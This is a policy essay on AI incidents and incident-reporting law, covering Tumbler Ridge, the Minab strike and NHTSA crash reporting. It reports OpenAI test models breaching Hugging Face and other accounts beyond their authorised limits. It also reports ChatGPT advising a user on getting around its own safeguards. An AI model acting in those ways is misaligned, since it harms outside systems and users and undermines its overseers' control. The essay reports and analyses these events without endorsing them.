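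The police already knew Van Rootselaar. After the shooting, the RCMP said officers had been to the family's home several times because of concerns about her mental health, and had taken her to be assessed. About two years before the attack, they had also seized guns from the house and later returned them to the lawful owner. Officers who had already dealt with her and given the guns back might have done little more after a call from OpenAI. But the call would have told them about the violent scenarios, which they could not see. OpenAI's reviewers had seen the scenarios but had no access to the police file. Seizing the guns again might not have disarmed her, because the RCMP said it had never seized the main gun used at the school.

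Suppose there was an 80% chance that the police would have visited, a 50% chance that they would then have found grounds to act, and a 40% chance that their action would still have stopped her in February. The chance that the call would have prevented the attack is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

A civil court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would reject the claim at 16%, but a phone call with a 16% chance of saving eight lives is still worth making. The percentages are guesses, and the RCMP has most of the evidence that could improve them. News organisations went to court for police documents and obtained hundreds of heavily redacted pages (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026, *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation*).

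The court may never decide this question. In December OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to warn anyone, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI says that after updates in autumn 2025, she wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

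Those figures help OpenAI answer the separate claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, but don't help it much with the phone call it didn't make. More than 1,800 refusals suggest that OpenAI had plenty to notice, although it may have counted them only after the shooting.

### If OpenAI reported every flagged account

According to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, the families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". OpenAI's stated reason for caution is that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person. Both reasons depend on how many false alarms there would be.

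Only OpenAI knows how many accounts it flags, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million users and the software flags one in 10,000 of them each year for violent content, or 90,000 accounts. Suppose also that 20 users a year commit a mass attack, and that the software flags 16 of them beforehand. If OpenAI reported every flagged account, the number of reports for each attacker would be

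90,000 / 16 = 5,625

Now suppose trained reviewers read the conversations first and refer 12 of the 16 attackers and 1% of everybody else to the police. The police would receive about 912 reports, or 76 for each attacker reported.

If 20 million of the users were Canadian, police there would receive about 2,000 reports a year under the first policy and 20 under the second. Canada has roughly 70,000 police officers, so even 2,000 reports would not overwhelm them. Most of the harm would be to people who had written a violent story or an angry message and then found officers at the door. Others might stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts.

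Reporting every flagged account would be a bad rule, but the argument for reporting the Tumbler Ridge account doesn't depend on it. People at OpenAI had already read these conversations, and some reportedly wanted to call the police. A duty to report only threats that trained reviewers find credible would be much less burdensome. It would also need to protect reviewers who decide in good faith not to report, or they would soon start reporting everything.

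OpenAI has since changed its guidelines and says it would report the same account under the new ones. Uber made a similar claim about the software it revised after Elaine Herzberg's death. OpenAI already knew about Van Rootselaar when it explained its new threshold, so her account could be expected to meet it. A better test of the threshold would be how many other accounts now meet it and what the police find when they follow them up.

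### Canada's attempts to see the conversations

Canada's government at first put pressure on OpenAI. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, met senior OpenAI leaders two weeks after the attack and said he was disappointed that they had offered no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

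OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The province's privacy commissioner had been asking for details of them since February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. In October OpenAI asked a provincial court to review that order, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A month earlier the company had told the court in California that the victims' lawsuits belonged in British Columbia, partly because so many witnesses and records were there.

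The magazine Mother Jones published some of the conversations, though a leak gives the public only what somebody has chosen to pass on. It reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its own safeguards, and the federal government said this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

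On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep the conversations entirely secret. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge set 8 December for the release of court filings that discuss the conversations, with narrow redactions of material such as guidance on making weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that the two sides still had to negotiate over the complete logs.

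The logs should show whether OpenAI's staff had good reason to see a credible threat in June 2025, but not what the police would have done if warned. The province also has a financial interest in the answer because, as Lee points out in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, it wants to recover its own costs, including the cost of a new school. Lee describes failure to warn as a real but difficult legal theory.

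### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a military AI system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings.

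Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Outdated intelligence and reliance on AI could both be but-for causes. An analyst working by hand from the same old records might have chosen the same building, which suggests that the records were to blame. But 1,000 targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. If that pace left nobody time to check a recent photograph, the children might have survived if the military hadn't used AI, even if the software handled its data correctly. Many people work on targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anybody spent on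 this one. The Pentagon's investigation may show that, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The strike does not appear to have led to any new American rule on AI-assisted targeting. In November governments at a UN conference agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). They had been discussing the subject for 13 years, so Minab can't be the main reason. Such rules might not cover a system whose suggestions a human approves.

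### Hugging Face and the requests for logs

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test compromised some accounts on other services and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI said that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the activity, but nobody outside OpenAI can properly check that claim without the logs.

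OpenAI had less control over the evidence in the Hugging Face incident than after Tumbler Ridge, because Hugging Face had its own records. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Altman to ask for a briefing. They wrote that Hugging Face had already detected and disrupted the intrusion by the time OpenAI got in touch (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

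Twenty-nine Democratic members of the House wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, asking it to publish its logs and answer 23 questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). One question was when OpenAI could have halted the incident and what that would have required. OpenAI replied on 31 August without releasing the logs. It referred the members to its own account and to a review by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

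Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. The outside investigators had six days of supervised access, did not see everything the models had written, and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Casar says OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the company let the tests continue both times. If so, OpenAI might have prevented the intrusion by pausing the tests after the first alert. How badly this reflects on the company depends on how often such alerts turn out to be harmless, and the same difficulty arises with flagged ChatGPT accounts.

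### What the proposed laws would have changed

Legislators introduced two bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits. In the Senate, Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees about the incident and argued for government testing, which he had proposed before the disclosure.

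| Proposal | What it would do | Likely effect on the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that is out of control | Little, because the intrusion seems to have ended before officials knew about it |
| Audit bill | Make developers of the most powerful models undergo security audits by accredited auditors | Possibly large, if auditors examined the systems used for testing |
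| Warner's proposal | Make companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release | Little, because the models were still in OpenAI's own tests |

A kill switch might help a great deal in a longer incident, but officials can use it only if somebody tells them about the incident in time. It would work better alongside a duty to report incidents quickly, which some states have begun to impose. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

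### Does more harm bring a stronger response?

In these three incidents, the response did not grow with the harm. About 120 children died in Minab, and apparently no American rule followed. Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, but Congress had two bills within days. After Tumbler Ridge, where eight people were killed, the clearest change was one OpenAI made to its own guidelines.

Three cases are too few to show what predicts the response, but some explanations are plausible. The victims in Minab were foreign, and the government that would have to write the rule had carried out the strike and was withholding the findings. Proposals to control advanced AI were already circulating when the Hugging Face incident gave legislators a reason to promote them.

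Legislators can also defend a strong response to a harmless incident if the incident reveals a danger that could become much worse, since expected future harm may have little to do with how many people have died so far. Introducing a bill is also easier than passing one. OpenAI's new threshold for calling the police may already have affected more people than either bill.

### A warning without a rate

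Those who see the Hugging Face incident as a needed warning have a good argument. If a company says its models can't get out of a test, one escape refutes the claim. Regulators who wait for a reliable estimate of how often models escape may have to wait for several more escapes, and a later one could do far more damage.

Sceptics are right that a single event gives very little information about frequency. If such incidents occur independently at a steady rate, and there has been one in the past year, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.025 to 5.6 a year, or from one every 40 years to more than five every year. A costly permanent rule might be excessive at the bottom of that range and inadequate at the top.

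The letter from Rep. Casar's office mentions three other incidents: two unsanctioned actions by agents running an OpenAI model in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one incident that an outside evaluator found. If all four counted as separate and equally serious, the range would narrow to between about one and ten a year. They probably shouldn't count equally, and people look harder for such incidents after a famous one.

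Calculating a rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of tests. The 29 legislators asked how many times OpenAI's models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, but none of their 23 questions covered how many tests the company had run.

In August 2026 an online forum post urged people worried about AI to amplify incidents that would justify the policies they already favoured, and to present those incidents in a way that would persuade a sceptic concerned about national security. The post argued that the public had hardly felt the Hugging Face incident because the victim was another AI company. It predicted that a breach at a hospital or an airport would have brought much stronger demands for regulation.

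That may be good political advice, and companies do much the same when they publicise flattering safety records. But people who hear only about incidents that campaigners have picked can't tell how common such incidents are, and repetition can start an availability cascade whether or not the danger is serious. The post listed Love Canal among the environmental movement's successes, although later studies found little sign of harm to residents.

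Publicising an incident to promote a policy is easier to defend if the policy would have changed what happened. Supporters of security audits can fairly cite the Hugging Face incident if the audits would cover a company's testing systems. Supporters of a kill switch would have to explain how officials could have used it before they knew there was anything to stop.

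## How proceedings and reporting rules settle what would have happened

After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. A jury could also hear a claim over the collision, California could restrict Waymo's permits, and legislators could question the company's executives. Only some of these bodies would have to decide what a human driver would have done.

### Five forums

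| Forum | Question | Access to evidence | Standard of proof | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigation | What probably caused the accident, and what would prevent another? | Subpoenas, its own tests, and data from companies that take part | No legal burden of proof | Nothing, but it makes recommendations |
| NHTSA defect inquiry | Does a defect pose an unreasonable risk to safety? | Compulsory requests for records and answers | More likely than not, if the company fights a recall in court | A recall |
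| State permit proceeding (California) | Are the cars safe to operate, and has the company been honest about them? | Mainly what the company provides | Officials' judgement, which the company can challenge at a hearing | Suspension or restriction of a permit |
| Civil jury | Is the defendant legally responsible for this person's harm? | Internal documents and sworn testimony from both sides | More likely than not, and usually a higher standard for punitive damages | Damages |
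| Legislative hearing | Does the law need to change? | Willing witnesses, and sometimes subpoenas | None | Nothing by itself, though a new law may follow |

The NTSB lets companies join an investigation as parties. They supply engineers and data, and in return they learn the facts early. They can't send lawyers or insurers, and they have no vote on the probable cause. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that companies are more willing to take part because the board has no regulatory power over them. Even so, in 2018 the board removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash because the company had published information that investigators had not yet checked. The arrangement favours companies over victims, since injured people and their families can't be parties.

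Federal law bars anyone suing for damages from using the board's report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence. Lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports. If the probable cause finding could decide a lawsuit, companies would have much more reason to fight over its wording. The drawback is that a jury has to work out the cause again, with experts paid by each side.

A defect inquiry covers every vehicle with the same part or software, and NHTSA does not have to prove that a defect caused any particular crash. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures was enough, and that "significant" only meant more than trivial. Most companies agree to a recall before the agency has to prove anything.

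Legislative hearings are a poor way to find out what would have happened in a particular case, because hardly anyone tests the witnesses' accounts. But a legislature is the right body to choose a baseline, such as the average driver or an attentive one, because elected representatives have a better claim to set it for everyone than jurors or an agency's engineers do.

### One incident, several answers

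Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that an attentive driver would have slowed for the crowd outside the concert hall and avoided the woman. If the law compares the taxi with an attentive driver, a civil jury should find for her. A criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, should not convict on the same evidence. NHTSA would want to know whether the operator's other taxis also fail to slow for crowds. The NTSB could recommend that the city keep illegally parked vans away from the hall, whoever was to blame.

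The state may be right to act on much weaker evidence. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that the taxis' software is faulty, but a fault would do $10 million of harm in the month it takes to check. The expected harm is

0.2 × $10 million = $2 million

If suspending the service for a month would cost the company and its passengers $1 million, the state should suspend it. A jury deciding whether the fault existed would reject the claim.

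These answers are compatible because the forums address different questions or weigh different mistakes, but they should still agree about plain facts. If a jury decides that a car hit someone at 6 mph and the NTSB finds that it was 8 mph, at least one of them is wrong, and their different powers don't justify the discrepancy.

### The Standing General Order

NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving automated driving through its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021. Cruise broke the order when it left the dragging out of its crash reports.

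The order applies to named carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* put their number at 106 in 2026. The order covers both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed at the same time, such as Autopilot.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a serious crash if the driving automation system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if nobody has shown that the system contributed. A news story or a lawsuit is enough to trigger the duty, even if the company has not verified the claim. The decision to report therefore doesn't depend on what caused the crash, and a company must file even if it is sure a human driver would have crashed too.

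Companies originally had to report serious crashes within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). Since June 2025 they have had five days. Serious crashes are those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A crash involving a driverless system also counts as serious if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly.

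NHTSA explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to staff weekends, though the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also usually called about the worst crashes right away. The longer deadline is therefore reasonable, although the Cruise case showed that a company can leave out the most important fact when it calls early.

Under another change in 2025, companies usually no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle runs into a robotaxi and does less than $1,000 of damage. This may have lost more useful information, because such crashes can be an early sign that a robotaxi brakes for no reason. The change also makes it harder to compare years, and it may explain part of the apparent fall in incidents per mile between 2024 and 2025.

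Reporting costs the industry little. NHTSA expects companies to spend some 19,200 hours a year on about 9,600 reports, which comes to about $2.4 million at the agency's estimate of $126 an hour for labour. When NHTSA proposed in 2026 to extend the collection for three years, most of the 14 public comments supported it. Many also suggested changes, but the agency made none.

### Why the counts cannot rank companies

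Suppose one company reports 50 crashes and another reports 10, but the first company's cars drove 100 million miles and the second's drove 5 million. The second company's crash rate is then four times as high, at 2 crashes per million miles compared with 0.5. Readers of the federal data can't calculate these rates, because the order does not require companies to report mileage or even the number of cars.

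Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they find out about. Some cars automatically transmit data after a crash, so their makers find out almost at once. Other carmakers may hear only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. If two carmakers each have 100 serious crashes, one might report 95 and the other 20. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns about both this problem and the lack of mileage data. Mileage figures wouldn't correct for the crashes companies miss, but robotaxi operators already know how far their cars drive, so asking them for a monthly figure would take little effort and make their reports far more useful.

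Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. NHTSA keeps them confidential while it considers the request. The description matters most for claims about what would have happened. Without it, a reader may learn that someone died while the system was on, but not whether another car had run a red light. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported on three more deadly crashes in federal filings and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

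Counts can still reveal a pattern. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. Five crashes of the same kind are a good reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how many miles people have driven with the software.

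### Reporting rules for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

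| Rule | Connection needed between the system and the harm | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | None, if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash | Five days, or the following month for minor crashes |
| SB 53 | Usually actual harm that resulted from the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours |
| Article 73 | A reasonably likely link, direct or indirect | 15 days, 10 after a death, or two for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

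California's SB 53 sets the most demanding threshold for reporting. One kind of reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means that a model materially contributed to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to actual harm. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), the only incident that developers must report before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have covered more near misses, but later amendments brought it close to California's law.

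Article 73 sets a lower threshold. After a death, a provider has to report as soon as it suspects that its system played a part. In an example from the European Commission's draft guidance, published in September 2025, a doctor harms a patient after relying on an AI system's mistaken reading of a scan, and the provider still has to report even though the doctor made the decision.

The reporting duty in Article 73 was set to apply from August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Article 73 will therefore have little effect before then. A separate duty to report serious incidents already covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

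SB 53 would not have covered the deaths linked to chatbots. Adam Raine's case involved one death, and even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight people killed and 27 wounded, falls below its threshold of 50. Europe's wording could cover both, but the company has to decide whether it suspects a link. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, so it might conclude that it had nothing to report.

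For chatbots, legislators can't simply copy NHTSA's trigger for crash reports, which is that a driving system was on just before the crash. That is a useful clue to the cause because a driving system is on for a limited time and directly controls the car. ChatGPT has so many users that tens of thousands of them may die by suicide each year regardless of what it does, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from a report on every death.

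The order's broad definition of notice would work better. A developer might have to report whenever a family, doctor or court tells it that a user died or was seriously hurt after discussing the danger with its chatbot. The developer would not have to admit that the chatbot made any difference.

### Databases built from the news

Where no official reports exist, researchers often use the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories about harms and near misses. It grew by about three quarters, from 547 incidents in September 2023 to 962 in March 2025. The total depends partly on what journalists cover and how much time volunteers have, so the increase doesn't show that AI became more harmful.

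In the student project *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) used software to group the database's articles by subject. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage then moved towards algorithms with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and from 2023 towards chatbots and fake images. Self-driving cars remained a distinct group throughout. The number of articles fell in 2022, which the students attribute to gaps in data collection.

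The database can miss many incidents that appear in federal records. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 41 Tesla crashes among the database's incidents in which a large technology company's product harmed its users. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) puts the number of reported crashes linked to Autopilot at more than 736 by 2023. Journalists have little reason to cover another crash after hundreds of similar ones. The database also relies almost entirely on stories in English.

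Even the number of articles about an incident is a poor measure of public interest. According to Richards and colleagues, one prolific contributor said they stop looking for more articles when new ones add nothing or when they run out of time.

The database's editors had tagged 163 articles about 48 incidents as containing an official response from whoever made or used the system, but Richards and colleagues found that only five did. Companies more often gave a journalist a brief comment, in some cases blaming a customer or supplier, and many of the tagged articles described other people's reactions.

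Incidents in which nobody could identify the developer or the user made up 9% of the database but 29% of the incidents tagged with a response. Most involved deepfakes. After students at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated fake nude images of their classmates, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and people called for new laws. Richards and colleagues conclude that an identifiable culprit does not necessarily bring more accountability, and suggest that people demand new laws because they have nobody to hold responsible.

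That is plausible, but 29% of 48 is only about 14 incidents. The editors began tagging responses in 2023, just as deepfakes were becoming common, which may explain part of the pattern. The database is useful for discovering kinds of harm that nobody had anticipated. But it mostly covers incidents that made the news, so legislators can't treat it as a sample of all AI harm or use it to judge which kinds are common.

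### Learning or punishment

Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine industries for lessons about AI. They found that a single reporting system rarely works well for both learning and punishment, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to someone who may fine them. They suggest governments may need a separate system for each.

Wei and Heim's best example of learning from incidents is American aviation. Pilots and other workers can report problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Many concern near misses, which are valuable because they are much more common than accidents. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm.

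The same design failed on the railways, where only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI may be more like the railways, since developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. A close partnership between companies and their regulator could also leave the regulator too friendly to the industry.

Compulsory reporting can work where voluntary reporting doesn't. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. But when some states exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim did not compare the costs and benefits of reporting systems for AI, so their work is better evidence about how to design one than about whether to have one.

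Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would add their own records to it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he writes that few have, partly because companies fear lawsuits. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability.

That might make products safer, but it could also hide evidence from people like the Raines, whose case relies on OpenAI's records of what it detected. A fairer compromise would protect the analysis a company writes after an incident and leave the original logs available to courts. The NTSB's rules similarly distinguish the agency's conclusions from the facts.

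McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities. He also welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026 that would define kinds of AI incident and establish a path to federal reporting. Starting with security would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would leave out suicides linked to chatbots, where the lack of data is worse.

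### An investigator for AI

Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), want companies to be required to report some incidents, with voluntary channels for other incidents and for the public. They also propose an independent agency to investigate the most serious incidents, and something like an aircraft's flight recorder for AI systems.

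A common federal standard would avoid the confusion in cybersecurity, where Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. An investigator with access to the logs could have settled some of the remaining disputes about Tumbler Ridge.

The flight recorder is harder to justify. Dixon and Frase recognise that companies will worry about trade secrets and security, but chatbot users have even more to lose, because the recorder would store what they confide, believing it to be private. A law could limit this by requiring companies to preserve conversations only after a serious incident or a credible warning.

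Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that reporting systems can grow gradually and do not need large new budgets or agencies. That is probably true of collecting reports, but reading and investigating them costs more. NHTSA alone can expect about 26 reports a day.

### Harm without a single incident

Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention. Of the ten incidents in the test, five were escalated, two led to a lower-level alert and three were discarded. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a cyberattack.

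The first criterion is whether AI was a cause. It led them to discard an incident that closely matches Tumbler Ridge, reasoning that the AI could have helped detect the attack but did not cause it. The criterion may be right for a system meant to catch dangerous AI, but it excludes a failure that could happen again at any company that monitors its users.

For chatbots and mental health, Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can say whether the harm in a single conversation would have occurred without the AI, so they grouped many conversations and judged the total. EU rules already require financial firms to do something similar for computer failures that share a root cause.

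For harms that continue all the time, they propose monitoring the rate and reporting an unusual change, much as banks track losses from fraud. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that rose to 0.08% after an update, the difference among 800 million users would be

800,000,000 × 0.0001 = 80,000 people a week

A regulator could ask about the update without proving that it harmed any particular user. The rise might still have another cause, such as more sensitive detection software, so the company would need to compare users who received the update with similar users who did not.

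The proposal needs definitions that all developers share and continuous data that only they hold. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that reliable baselines will take time to build. A baseline can also make an existing harm seem normal, because a chatbot that has always harmed the same share of its users would never show an unusual change. Gomez and colleagues would also allow fixed limits, which could catch such a chatbot, but someone would have to decide how much harm is acceptable.
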